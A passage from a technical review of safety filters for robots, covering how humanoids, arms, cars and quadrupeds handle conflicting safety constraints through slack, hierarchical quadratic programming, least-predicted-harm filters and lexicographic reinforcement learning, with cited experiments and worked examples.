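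An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset guided both arms of a real G1 into a cabinet with a tight opening and deliberately made risky movements. p-SSA kept the arms from hitting the cabinet or each other, even though it had to relax some constraints. The demonstration had no baseline or count of trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that once p-SSA relaxes a constraint, they can't bound the violation, so no safety guarantee holds.

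### A humanoid that met no conflicts

In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reported no conflicts between constraints on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid with 33 degrees of freedom. They filtered its joint velocities to enforce joint limits, limits on reach, and avoidance of obstacles and self-collisions, and observed no infeasible QPs. They credit the redundancy of the upper body, which has more joints than its tasks need and so can usually satisfy a constraint in several ways. For robots with fewer joints, they recommend slack.

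Redundancy probably helps, because the G1 had fewer infeasible steps when it could move its base. But TOCABI has 19 joints in its arms and waist, only two more than the G1, so redundancy can't easily explain the whole difference.

The number of obstacles seems more important. In their obstacle-avoidance experiment, Lee and colleagues placed a single small box between paper cups and a basket, while the G1 had up to 50 spheres around it. Their filter also has no limits on joint speed, so its constraints can conflict with each other but not with the motors' speed limits.

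The form of the constraints also affects how often they conflict. With the filter on TOCABI, standing still satisfies every constraint as long as the obstacles are stationary and every gap is larger than a small buffer. The rule on the G1 forbids standing still as soon as any body part enters a margin, and the robot has to retreat from everything nearby at once, which makes conflicts much more likely in clutter. Nobody has run both filters on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

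TOCABI also wasn't always safe when a feasible command existed. Its filter has a setting for how much error to allow for in following the commanded velocities. With a cautious setting, the filter kept the hand clear of the box all four times the operator steered it that way. With a less cautious setting, the hand's collision shape entered the box's in all three trials, by up to 8 centimetres.

### Filtering policies that already exist

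The desired commands in these experiments came from conventional controllers, but many humanoids now run learned motion-tracking policies. These take a reference motion, for example from a person wearing a headset, and output joint commands that reproduce it while keeping the robot balanced. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) tested whether two such policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, were safe without a filter. They gave the policies motions that would make the arms collide with each other or drive a hand into a table. For each combination of method and motion, they ran 100 simulated trials at speeds from half to double normal.

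The table gives the percentage of frames in which the robot violated the constraint, for TWIST2 and then SONIC.

| Where the filter acts | Self-collision | Hand and table |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6 / 37.7 | 20.6 / 18.9 |
| Reference motion going into the policy | 8.5 / 7.5 | 12.6 / 7.6 |
| Torques coming out of the policy | 0.35 / 1.24 | 0.28 / 3.10 |
| Both | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.29 |

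The self-collision result is more telling because a table can be new to the policy, but the robot's own shape was known during training, and both policies still failed to avoid self-collisions. Making the reference motion safe wasn't enough, because the policies overshot it. On a real G1, filtering only the torques left small violations during fast movements, and filtering both the reference and the torques worked best.

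Morton and colleagues expect occasional conflicts when a robot has many constraints and limited actuators, so all their filters include slack. They also describe failures that no choice of slack can fix, because the filter accounts for only the next command. A robot walking towards a bar at head height can satisfy the collision constraint at first by bending backwards or crouching forwards, but bending backwards makes it fall. If an obstacle approaches a standing robot and the filter assumes that the feet stay planted, no command avoids the collision. The robot has to take a step, and something other than the filter has to determine when. Morton and colleagues used a simple rule to trigger a footstep planner, and they say it works in most cases but gives no firm guarantee.

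A filter can also disturb the policy whose actions it corrects. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the filter corrected the torso, and the policy responded with a sharp forward bend and a raised knee. As the robot recovered, its hand ran into another constraint, so the filter began correcting the recovery as well.

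The remedy, CoFiT, continues the policy's training with the filter switched on. It adds information about the nearest constraint to the policy's input and penalises the policy for needing large corrections. It also penalises the largest slack, because when the filter relaxes a constraint, the policy could otherwise push further into the conflict without a larger penalty. In simulation, CoFiT cut the time in violation by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC, compared with training with the filter but without these additions. On a real G1 reaching towards a ball, the operator had to stop five of ten baseline trials and none of the ten with CoFiT.

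### Least predicted harm

To avoid a trap, a controller has to judge how the whole movement will end. Rui Chen's thesis, *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), combines p-SSA with a learned estimate of long-term safety. Because the estimate is imperfect, some conflicts remain, and the thesis uses p-SSA for those. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the long-term estimate into the filter.

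They start from a harm function that is positive when the robot violates safety and grows with the severity of the violation. A neural network, the safety critic, then estimates Q(x, u): the lowest peak harm the robot can still achieve if it takes command u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If Q is zero or less, the robot should be able to stay safe. A further network acts as the filter. Its training minimises

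‖u − u_policy‖² + λ·max(0, Q(x, u) + m)

where m is a small margin and λ a large penalty. When some commands meet the condition Q + m ≤ 0, the filter learns to pick one close to the policy's. When none does, the penalty applies to every command, and the filter moves towards the one with the least predicted peak harm. No separate emergency controller is needed. The policy itself trains through the filter on task reward alone.

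FAITH's guarantee comes from the theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. The theorem requires a filter that never lets the robot leave the states from which it can stay safe, and never changes a command that would keep it there. If training also finds the best possible policy, that policy earns as much reward as any safe policy could. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't cover the controller they deploy, because its filter is only an approximation. A separate bound applies to states with no safe command, where the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, with D the largest distance between two commands. This bound assumes that training minimises the loss exactly for every input, and it limits only predicted harm, which may differ from actual harm.

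The simplest test was a double integrator, a point on a line with limited acceleration. It had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, while the reward drew it towards points 2 units away. From starting states where safety was possible, FAITH stayed safe in every episode and earned a nearly optimal return (−220.6, against −219.4). From the other states, its average peak harm was 0.15, the same as the optimal controller's. An ordinary RL policy with a heavy penalty for violations matched this result. FAITH depends heavily on λ. When Zhang and colleagues cut its maximum to a quarter, the safety rate fell to 0.01%. Like r-SSA, FAITH combines safety and closeness to the policy in one weighted sum, so someone has to make the safety weight large enough.

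In a driving task from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated RL tasks, FAITH was the only method tested that had no violations. Zhang and colleagues then simulated a 29-joint G1 humanoid that had to keep all 31 links out of regions representing people. They compared FAITH with an unfiltered policy and with a filter that models the robot as a simple moving body and corrects only its walking velocity. Each test had 4,096 episodes.

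When the robot was walking, FAITH was safe in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% for the unfiltered policy, and kept 97% of that policy's return. The velocity filter also reached 99.95% at its most cautious settings, but with a lower return. At a looser setting, it was safe in 99.71% of episodes with almost the same return as FAITH.

In another test, the robot received a push at the start of each episode. FAITH was safe in 85.45% of episodes, the best velocity filter in 84.52% and the unfiltered policy in 21.53%. In episodes where every method failed, FAITH's average peak penetration was 0.153 (presumably in metres), compared with 0.165 for the best velocity filter. The difference is small relative to the standard deviations, which were 0.184 and 0.140.

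FAITH's safety in the push test came with a much lower return, 80.0 against 115.5 for the safest velocity filter. After a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region. Zhang and colleagues count only harm to people as unsafe, not falls, so their definition already ranks clearance above balance. They measure harm as the deepest penetration by any link, so a hand 10 centimetres inside the region counts the same as a torso 10 centimetres inside. If both were inside, p-SSA would instead add up their squared violations.

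In demonstrations with boxes in place of a person, a real G1 also recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues collected no safety statistics on the hardware, and their measure of harm doesn't include how hard the robot hits someone or how badly it might injure them.

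## Fixed priority orders at every control step: a driving controller and a robot arm

p-SSA, the filter on the G1 humanoid, has two levels: all the safety constraints together, and the policy's command below them. A designer who knows which safety constraints matter more can add further levels. The controller then handles the constraints in a fixed priority order and applies the same order at every control step, whatever the situation.

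### Solving one level at a time

The standard technique is hierarchical quadratic programming (HQP), which replaces the single QP with a short sequence of them. Write A_k(x)u ≥ c_k(x) for the constraints at level k, and s_k for their slacks. Starting from the top, the controller solves this for each level:

minimise ‖s_k‖² subject to A_k(x)u ≥ c_k(x) − s_k, s_k ≥ 0, and A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x) − s_j* for every higher level j

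It then fixes the slacks it found, s_k*, and moves to the next level. At level 2, it considers only commands that violate level 1 as little as possible. Of those, it considers at level 3 only the ones that violate level 2 the least. After the last level, one more QP picks the remaining command nearest to the policy's.

If the robot on the track has the follower condition (u ≥ 1.2) first and the wall condition (u ≤ 0.2) second, level 1 needs no slack and allows all speeds from 1.2 upwards. At level 2, the smallest possible violation is 1.0, at a speed of 1.2. Fixing the slack at 1.0 relaxes the wall condition to u ≤ 1.2, so the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second whatever speed the policy proposes.

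HQP never adds slacks from different levels together, so it doesn't need weights to compare them. If the designer measures the wall gap in centimetres, the frozen slack becomes 100 instead of 1.0, but the robot still drives at 1.2. With penalised slack in a single QP, the same change of units altered which object the robot hit first. Units and weights still matter for constraints that share a level, because reducing one violation can increase another.

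HQP comes from humanoid motion control, where a robot with many joints has several tasks to do at once. An older method handled ranked equality tasks, such as placing a hand at a point. Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber (2011), in *Kinematic control of redundant manipulators*, extended it to inequalities and simulated the extended method on the humanoid HRP-2. Escande, Mansard and Wieber, in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, developed a solver for strict hierarchies that contain both equalities and inequalities.

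Solving several QPs per control step used to be slow. *Fast Resolution of Hierarchized Inverse Kinematics with Inequality Constraints* (2010) gave the usual time as about 5 milliseconds for a robot with 50 degrees of freedom, and reduced it to about 0.1 milliseconds before extending the solver to inequalities. Modern solvers save time partly through the freezing itself. Once a constraint is at its limit, lower levels can change the command only in directions that don't affect that constraint, so each level has fewer unknowns than the one above.

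*Large-Scale Hierarchical Decision-Making in Robot Control via ADMM* (Pfeiffer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to a G1 that also has to choose its footholds from 200 stepping stones. The solver starts from the previous control step's solution. On large problems, at low to moderate accuracy, it cut computation time by up to 23.5% compared with an earlier specialised solver. Humanoid walking needed high accuracy, for which the method is less well suited.

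### The prioritized intersection

The same idea can be stated in terms of sets of commands. Uniform enforcement takes the ordinary intersection of the sets that the constraints allow, and that intersection may be empty. The prioritized intersection of U₁ and U₂, written U₁ ◁ U₂, contains the commands in U₁ that violate U₂ the least. It is meant to have three properties:

- every command in it belongs to U₁, so the lower-ranked set can never override the higher-ranked one
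- if U₁ and U₂ overlap, it equals their ordinary intersection
- if U₁ contains any command, so does U₁ ◁ U₂

For a longer list, the controller forms U₁ ◁ U₂, takes the prioritized intersection of the result with U₃, and continues down the list.

The guarantee that a command exists depends on the last property, which fails for some sets. Suppose the command has two components. Let U₁ contain the commands with u₁ > 0 and u₂ ≥ 1/u₁, the region above one branch of a hyperbola, and let U₂ require u₂ ≤ 0. Every command in U₁ violates U₂, because u₂ is positive there. At u₁ = 10 the violation can be as small as 0.1, and at u₁ = 1,000 it can be as small as 0.001. Increasing u₁ brings the smallest possible violation arbitrarily close to zero, but it never reaches zero. No command in U₁ therefore violates U₂ the least, and the prioritized intersection is empty.

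This can't happen with polyhedra, sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, because a sum of squared slacks always reaches its minimum on a non-empty polyhedron, even an unbounded one. The sets in a safety filter are normally polyhedra, since at a fixed state every barrier condition is a half-space and actuator limits are usually simple ranges. If they aren't, a minimum still exists as long as U₁ is closed and bounded and the violation varies continuously with the command. Real actuators have limits, so the hyperbola example matters mainly for models that leave those limits out.

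Numerical solvers reproduce these properties only approximately. DAQP, an open-source QP solver with a routine for prioritized intersections, adds a small penalty on the size of the command to keep its calculations stable. This penalty can cause it to freeze a tiny slack even when the constraints are compatible. The designer can make the penalty very small, but a constraint that must hold exactly still needs a small margin.

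### When the set is still empty

A ranking helps only if the lower-ranked constraints can be relaxed. *PlaCo* (2025), which describes a QP-based framework for robot planning and control, notes that all hard constraints must be consistent with one another. If a designer ranks the follower above the wall but codes both conditions as hard constraints, no valid command exists for the robot on the track, just as with no ranking.

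The top-level constraints can also have no solution on their own. Designers often allow no slack at this level, because they reserve it for constraints they consider non-negotiable. For example, the track robot's motor limit of 1 metre per second conflicts with the follower condition, so if the designer puts both at the top, HQP fails before it reaches the wall condition.

Giving the motor limit alone the highest priority fixes this, since a motor can always produce some speed. The follower condition comes second, with a slack of 0.2, so the robot drives at 1.0, the closest its motor can get to the required speed. The follower is still just as dangerous, but the solver now returns a speed where it would otherwise have returned nothing.

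Designers may be unwilling to give a collision constraint any slack. In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) give collision avoidance top priority in their robot arm's controller, along with the limits on joint position, speed and torque. They acknowledge that at least one command has to satisfy all of these constraints. They suggest warning the operator, for example through a virtual reality headset, before the arm reaches a state where no command does, but this relies on the operator reacting in time.

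### What an arbitrary order costs

Add a third constraint to the track, a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, and ignore the motor limit again:

- A (follower): u ≥ 1.2
- B (wall): u ≤ 0.2
- C (speed limit): u ≤ 0.5

There are six possible orders, and HQP gives three different speeds.

| Order | Speed | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or A, C, B | 1.2 | A | B by 1.0, C by 0.7 |
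| B, A, C or B, C, A or C, B, A | 0.2 | B and C | A by 1.0 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | C | A by 0.7, B by 0.3 |

The order A, B, C satisfies one constraint, and B, A, C satisfies two. If the follower is a forklift and the wall is padded, satisfying only A may be the right choice. The number of satisfied constraints doesn't determine which order is better when somebody has judged that one constraint matters more than the other two together.

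A fixed order causes a problem when nobody has made that judgement. Suppose the designers agreed that the wall ranks above the speed limit but never discussed where the follower ranks. Three total orders are consistent with their agreement: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. The programmer has to pick one to write the code. If A is first, the robot drives at 1.2 and violates two constraints. If A is second or third, it drives at 0.2 and violates one. Nothing in the designers' ranking favours either speed, yet the robot will drive at the same one every time this conflict occurs.

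Dropping the ranking isn't obviously better. With equal weights on squared slack, the robot would drive at about 0.63 and violate all three constraints, while even an arbitrary order satisfies some of them.

### A car with six levels of constraints

A simulated driving test applies a fixed priority order to a larger problem. The car travels at constant speed, and the controller only steers. It uses model predictive control, which plans a sequence of commands with a model of the car, carries out the first and then plans again. Each plan covers 30 steps of 10 milliseconds. The model describes the car's sideways position, heading, sideslip and rate of turn. It is linear, so all the constraints on the plan form polyhedra.

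The designers ranked the constraints like this:

1. The steering angle stays within 30 degrees, because the mechanism can't turn further.
2. The slip angles of the front and rear tyres stay within 8 degrees, so that the car remains controllable.
3. The car stays on the road.
4. The car avoids the most important of three obstacles.
5. It avoids the second most important.
6. It avoids the least important.

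The steering limit is the only constraint at the top level, so the top set is never empty. The controller finds the smallest slacks for the other five levels in turn. From the remaining plans, it picks the one that best balances bringing the car back to the middle of the road against keeping steering to a minimum.

The obstacles were placed so that the car couldn't avoid them all. In three scenarios with the same obstacles ranked differently, the car took three different paths, and each time it gave up avoiding the lower-ranked obstacles when it had to. The designers could change which obstacle the car would hit just by reordering the list, without tuning any penalties.

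A strict order also has drawbacks. Tyre slip ranks above every obstacle, so the car would hit even the most important obstacle if avoiding it meant letting a tyre slip by 8.1 degrees, just over the 8-degree limit. The designers chose this ranking because a car with sliding tyres is out of control. That makes sense for a large excess but is much less convincing for a tenth of a degree, particularly as the limit is presumably a round number with some margin. HQP cannot allow a slight excess to avoid a collision unless the designer adds another level with a looser limit.

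The designers solved the hierarchy with DAQP. Solving it and choosing the final plan fit within the 10 milliseconds available at each step. Computation took longer when there were more conflicts. The designers say two existing hierarchical solvers, lexls and NIPM, would have been too slow for this controller.

They also compared the three solvers on random problems with 50 unknowns and ten levels of up to 20 constraints each, generating 1,000 problems for each mix of equalities and inequalities. DAQP was the fastest, and its lead was larger when more of the constraints were inequalities, as safety limits usually are. It saves time by calculating the slacks without treating them as extra unknowns, and by starting each level from the constraints that were at their limits on the level above.

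In a control loop, the slowest solve times matter as well as the average, because one late answer can cause trouble. *NIPM-HLSP*, which describes the NIPM solver, claims that it avoids the large variations in computation time seen in active-set methods, which start with a guess about which constraints are at their limits and correct it step by step. DAQP is an active-set method, and the extra time it needed in harder conflicts fits that description. The slower steps still met the deadline in this test, but a full driving controller would have more constraints and also control speed.

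The test used no learned components, but the same hierarchy could also adjust the commands of a neural network policy. Its last objective would then be to minimize the distance from the policy's original command.

### Relaxing the lower constraint on a walking robot

Designers have also ranked barrier conditions directly. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) consider a robot whose planned path runs through a region it should avoid. The controller must satisfy the condition from one barrier function, b₁, which protects the more dangerous region, but it may relax the condition from the other, b₂.

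Their simpler program, the Relaxed-CBF-QP, puts slack on the second condition only:

minimise λ_u‖u − u_policy‖² + λ_δ δ² subject to b₁′ ≥ −κ₁b₁, b₂′ ≥ −κ₂b₂ − δ, δ ≥ 0, and u within the actuator limits

(CBF stands for control barrier function. Lee and colleagues allow any suitable increasing function in place of κb, and their desired command comes from a conventional tracking controller, not a learned policy.)

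As on the track, a robot can break a barrier condition without yet breaking the constraint. The relaxed condition is equivalent to b₂′ ≥ −κ₂(b₂ + δ/κ₂), an ordinary barrier condition for a boundary δ/κ₂ beyond the real one. The robot may use up its margin faster, but the constraint holds until the margin is gone. If the robot is 1 metre from the edge of the region, with κ₂ = 1 per second and a constant slack of 0.5, it can't reach the edge in less than 1.1 seconds. If the conflict ends sooner, the robot never enters the region. A robot already inside has no such margin, so the slack means it leaves more slowly or goes deeper.

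The second program, the Hierarchical-CBF-QP, works in two steps. It first runs a filter with the lower-ranked constraint alone and records the resulting rate of change of b₂, which we can call r₂. Then it solves

minimise λ_u‖u − u_policy‖² + λ_δ δ² subject to b₁′ ≥ −κ₁b₁, b₂′ + δ = r₂, and u within the actuator limits

This pulls b₂ towards the rate it would have had if the other constraint didn't exist. Here δ can have either sign.

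Despite its name, the Hierarchical-CBF-QP minimises the lower-priority violation and the deviation from the desired command together in one cost, rather than the violation first, so the weights still matter. Let the wall on the track be the first constraint and the follower the second, and suppose the policy's desired command is to reverse at 1 metre per second. HQP commands 0.2 forward, the fastest speed the wall condition allows. With equal weights, the Hierarchical-CBF-QP commands 0.1, trading some protection against the follower for a command closer to the policy's. With a weight of 5 on δ², it also commands 0.2.

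The Relaxed-CBF-QP gives the same two answers here. If the desired command violates the lower condition, the filter in the first step meets that condition with equality, so r₂ equals −κ₂b₂. When the two constraints then conflict, both programs penalise the same shortfall, and equal weights produce the same command. The programs can differ when the desired command satisfies the lower condition with a margin, because the Hierarchical-CBF-QP penalises losing that margin, while the Relaxed-CBF-QP only penalises falling below the limit.

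Lee and colleagues tested both controllers on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Heavy boxes stood in the more dangerous region, and the other region was covered in artificial turf with a lighter box at its centre. With the Relaxed-CBF-QP, the robot hit the lighter box but still reached its goal. With the Hierarchical-CBF-QP, it went round the box.

It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the new structure. The researchers chose the Hierarchical-CBF-QP's weights by simulating random samples, and made the penalty grow as the robot went deeper into the turf region. They don't report the Relaxed-CBF-QP's weights, or repeated trials of either controller. In simulation, raising the penalty kept the robot further out of the region but increased its tracking error. With very large penalties, the robot moved so far from its path that it had difficulty returning.

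For more than two constraints, Lee and colleagues tried putting all the slacks into one weighted objective. They found the result too sensitive to the weights. With poor weights, the controller could reduce a lower-ranked violation by increasing a higher-ranked one. Their alternative solves the levels in sequence and freezes each slack, as HQP does, but it freezes the rate of each barrier function as an equality. Lower levels therefore can't increase a higher-ranked margin even when doing so would have no downside, and each equality usually removes one degree of freedom from the command.

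### A robot arm with a handle

Luo and colleagues used a Franka Emika Panda arm with seven joints. A person holds a handle at its end, as a patient might in rehabilitation, and a conventional controller makes the arm behave like a spring and damper. If a safety filter changes the joint torques, the handle may suddenly feel different.

An ordinary filter finds the torques closest to the controller's, but a small change in torques can cause a large change at the handle. Luo and colleagues therefore split the torques into a part that affects the handle and a part that doesn't, called the null-space component, which can move the elbow while the hand stays still. Below the hard limits in the top set, their first hierarchy was:

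1. Preserve the controller's forces at the handle.
2. Keep the arm's total kinetic energy below a limit.
3. Preserve the controller's null-space torques.

This order ranks performance above a safety limit. Luo and colleagues justify this by saying that a safe energy limit is hard to define because it depends on the person and the kind of contact. They also treat briefly exceeding the energy limit as more tolerable than a collision, so they keep collision avoidance in the top set.

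The baseline was a single QP that treated all safety tasks equally, with the energy limit as a hard constraint. In the first experiment, the controller's target position jumped by 20 centimetres. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, this jump stored 4 joules in the virtual spring, which the arm then converted into motion. The baseline stayed within the energy limit but changed the forces at the handle considerably. HQP left the handle forces unchanged but let the energy exceed the limit.

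HQP had little room to do better. The handle's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, and the arm has seven joints, so preserving the forces at the handle leaves one direction in which the torques can still change. Level 2 had to slow the whole arm using that direction alone, so the null-space torques changed a lot, while the baseline hardly used them.

The slack also works differently from the slack on the quadruped. Luo and colleagues put δ inside the barrier function, so b is the energy limit plus δ, minus the current energy. Any slack raises the limit, and the arm can exceed the original limit while δ is above zero. The controller recalculates the smallest possible slack at every step.

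In the second experiment, a force of up to 25 newtons pushed and pulled the handle 0.6 times per second. Luo and colleagues also tested ranking the energy limit above the handle forces. As with the car, changing the order was enough to change which requirement the arm compromised. With the energy limit first, the arm never exceeded it for the sake of its behaviour at the handle. With the handle forces first, they stayed closer to the controller's, but the energy went over the limit.

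This test used a virtual force to make it repeatable, so nobody was holding the handle. Both experiments also tested a conflict between an energy limit and performance, so they don't show how the arm would respond to a conflict between two safety constraints. A collision constraint and a torque limit would both be in the top set, so HQP would have no command to return if they conflicted.

### Plans that get stuck

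HQP solves for one instant at a time. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026), which uses HQP to generate training data for a learned policy, calls this a key drawback because the controller doesn't account for how an interaction will turn out. The obvious remedy is to apply the priority order to whole plans, as the steering controller did over 0.3 seconds.

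With longer plans and realistic models, the problem is usually no longer convex. In a convex problem, a solver that keeps reducing the objective finds the overall minimum. In a non-convex one, it may stop at a plan that every small change makes worse, even though a very different plan would be better. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right is a typical case, because all the plans in between hit it. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) identifies non-convexity as a difficulty for mobile robots with arms. It adds that common solvers can't tell without a lot of computation whether a level has one best solution or several, and lower levels can affect the plan only if there are several.

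Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues argue in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) that solving level by level makes such failures more likely. The solver chooses a plan for the higher levels without considering the lower ones, and by the time it gets to the lower ones, it may no longer be able to reach the better plans.

In their toy problem, the decision is a point (x₁, x₂). The first-ranked rule has a violation of (x₂² − 1)², which is zero along the two lines x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The second has a violation of (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)², which is lowest at (1, 2). The best point under the ranking is (1, 1). A level-by-level solver that starts at (−1.5, −1.5) would go to the nearer line, x₂ = −1, and stay there, since leaving it would violate the first rule. The best point on that line is (1, −1), where the second rule's violation is 9, compared with 1 at (1, 1).

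Lexicographic Descent, the alternative they propose, minimises a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower-ranked ones, with the lowest shrinking fastest. The lower rules help steer the search towards a good region early on, then lose influence until the first rule dominates, as in a strict ranking.

The method is less reliable when the weights shrink too quickly. In the toy problem, it reached the best point from only 2.5% of 10,000 random starting points when the second rule's weight shrank exponentially, from 73.5% with a slower schedule, and from all of them with the slowest. Penlington and colleagues prove that the method approaches points where no small change would improve the first-ranked rule, which the level-by-level method also guarantees. They don't prove that it finds the best plan.

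The paper first appeared in September 2024 under a different title, and the driving results come from its revision of 29 October 2026. Penlington and colleagues simulated traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving scenes. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The car made a new four-second plan every 0.1 seconds and had five rules, in this order of priority: avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time, and keep to the lane. Both methods got the same number of solver steps.

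The first test used 150 ordinary scenarios in which the recorded driver had obeyed the first three rules. The two methods tied in 117. In two others, the level-by-level method settled on a poor solution at what Penlington and colleagues call its lane level (probably the carriageway rule, since other rules ranked below it). The car left the road and stopped, and the lower levels could not correct this.

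The second test had 15 variants of one scene that differed slightly in the car's starting position and speed. A queue blocked the car's lane and the lane to its right. A vehicle from the left cut in ahead and braked, and another stood at the car's destination, so arriving on time was impossible. The car could wait behind the queue or change to the free lane on its left. Changing lanes broke the lane rule but brought the car closer to its destination, and arrival had higher priority.

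The level-by-level method waited in all 15 variants. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and did better under the ranking in 13. In one of the other two, it exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 metres per second for 0.2 seconds. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

The table gives the average violation of each rule, with zero meaning none.

| Rule, highest first | Ordinary: Lexicographic Descent | Ordinary: level by level | Cut-in: Lexicographic Descent | Cut-in: level by level |
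|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0.00059 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.000056 |
| Stay on the carriageway | 0.00003 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Obey the speed limit | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.00035 | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Keep to the lane | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

In the ordinary scenarios, Lexicographic Descent did better on every rule, although a few bad cases account for the level-by-level method's violations. The cut-in results are less clear, since there the level-by-level method had smaller average violations of all three top-ranked rules. Its car waits behind a queue, which is safe. Most of the difference on collisions and the carriageway must come from the two exceptions, because differences of up to 0.001 per rule were ignored in the count of 13. Still, a designer who ranks collisions first might reasonably prefer the car that waits.

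The cut-in test was also harder for both methods than normal driving, because Penlington and colleagues started each new plan from zero instead of from the previous plan, to stop earlier plans from influencing the choice. In the ordinary scenarios, where both methods kept their previous plans, they rarely got stuck, but two of the 150 runs still ended off the road.

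## Fixed priority orders in training: lexicographic reinforcement learning

The controllers for the car and the robot arm reapply their priority order at every control step. Designers can also build an order into training, so that the policy learns it before the robot is switched on. In lexicographic RL, they rank several expected costs, and training reduces a lower-ranked cost only as far as the higher-ranked ones allow. Most safe RL has no such ranking, which causes problems when the constraints conflict.

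### Budgets that no policy can meet

With several constraints, the cost-and-budget formulation from the background section becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every cost k

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward over an episode (one run of the task), J_k(π) is its expected total of cost k, and d_k is the budget for that cost. A policy is admissible if it stays within every budget.

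Take an invented example, a car in traffic that moves faster than the speed limit. There are three candidate policies.

| Policy | Collisions per 100 trips | Minutes over the limit per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the traffic | 0.5 | 3 |
| Drive at a speed in between | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Keep to the limit | 3 | 0.5 |

No policy meets both a budget of one collision per 100 trips and a budget of one minute over the limit, though both budgets seem reasonable. The first policy meets only the collision budget, and the last policy meets only the other. Picking a policy at random for each trip doesn't help, because collisions per 100 trips plus minutes over the limit come to at least 3 for every policy, and therefore for every mixture, while the budgets add up to only 2.

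Training methods often turn the budgets into penalties, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They maximise

J_R(π) − Σλ_k(J_k(π) − d_k)

and adjust the weights λ_k, called Lagrange multipliers, as they go. A multiplier rises while its cost is over budget and falls while it is under. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes raising the multiplier until the policy satisfies the constraint. For the car, that never happens. Once both multipliers are large, the method settles on the in-between policy, which has the smallest total overrun. That policy exceeds both budgets by 0.5, so both multipliers keep rising and the reward counts for less and less.

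The theory usually excludes this case. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which uses a separate multiplier for each state, proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit.

Large multipliers also make training unstable because they cause very large changes to the policy, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues explain in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which these changes grew until performance collapsed completely. Roy and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the weights on the reward and the costs so that they always sum to 1. This keeps training stable, but the car still has no admissible policy.

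Ranking the constraints resolves the car's conflict. The car keeps pace with traffic if avoiding collisions ranks first, and keeps to the speed limit if the limit does.

### LexiSafe: one training phase per cost

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a priority order to offline learning, in which the policy trains only on recorded data. Training has one phase for each cost, in order of priority, and a last phase for the reward. In the formal problem, each cost phase minimizes the expected value of its own cost while meeting the budgets of all earlier phases, and the reward phase maximizes reward while meeting every budget. In every phase, the policy has to stay close to the one that produced the data, because cost estimates are unreliable for actions that hardly appear in the data.

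For each cost, neural networks learn how much of it to expect after a given action, and how much to expect in that state in general. The difference, A_c, is positive if the action is costlier than usual. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(−β_c A_c)

With β_c = 1, an action gets a weight of 0.37 if its expected cost is 1 above the usual, and 2.7 if it is 1 below.

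The reward phase continues training the same network, which could easily forget what it learned about safety. To prevent this, the weight on each action combines its advantage in reward, A_r, with a penalty for cost:

exp(β_r A_r − λA_c)

The multiplier λ rises when the estimated cost is over budget. With several costs, the reward phase subtracts one such penalty for each.

This protects the earlier phases much less firmly than a hierarchical QP, which freezes each slack before moving on. The update for a second cost contains only that cost, so it can undo progress on the first. The phases can alternate during training, which allows later updates to reduce the first cost again. If the budgets conflict, as they do for the car, no policy is admissible in the reward phase. Both multipliers then rise, and the sum of penalties gives the higher-ranked cost no precedence, so LexiSafe's last phase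 works like the unranked method.

Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for the version with a single cost. With high probability, the policy from the cost phase exceeds its budget by no more than an error ε, and the final policy's reward is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the amount of data this requires grows in proportion to

T⁴/ε²

where T is the effective length of the task in steps. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length takes sixteen times as much. Larger networks need more data too, and so do additional cost phases.

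The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The data must cover every situation the learned policy would get into, and the networks must be able to represent the true costs exactly. The proof of the cost bound also assumes that some policy can meet the budget, so it doesn't apply when none can. The bound covers the policy before the reward phase, but the robot will run the policy that comes out of that phase. Yang and colleagues assume that the reward phase preserves safety, which they say should hold empirically.

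### Crash and speed costs, ranked both ways

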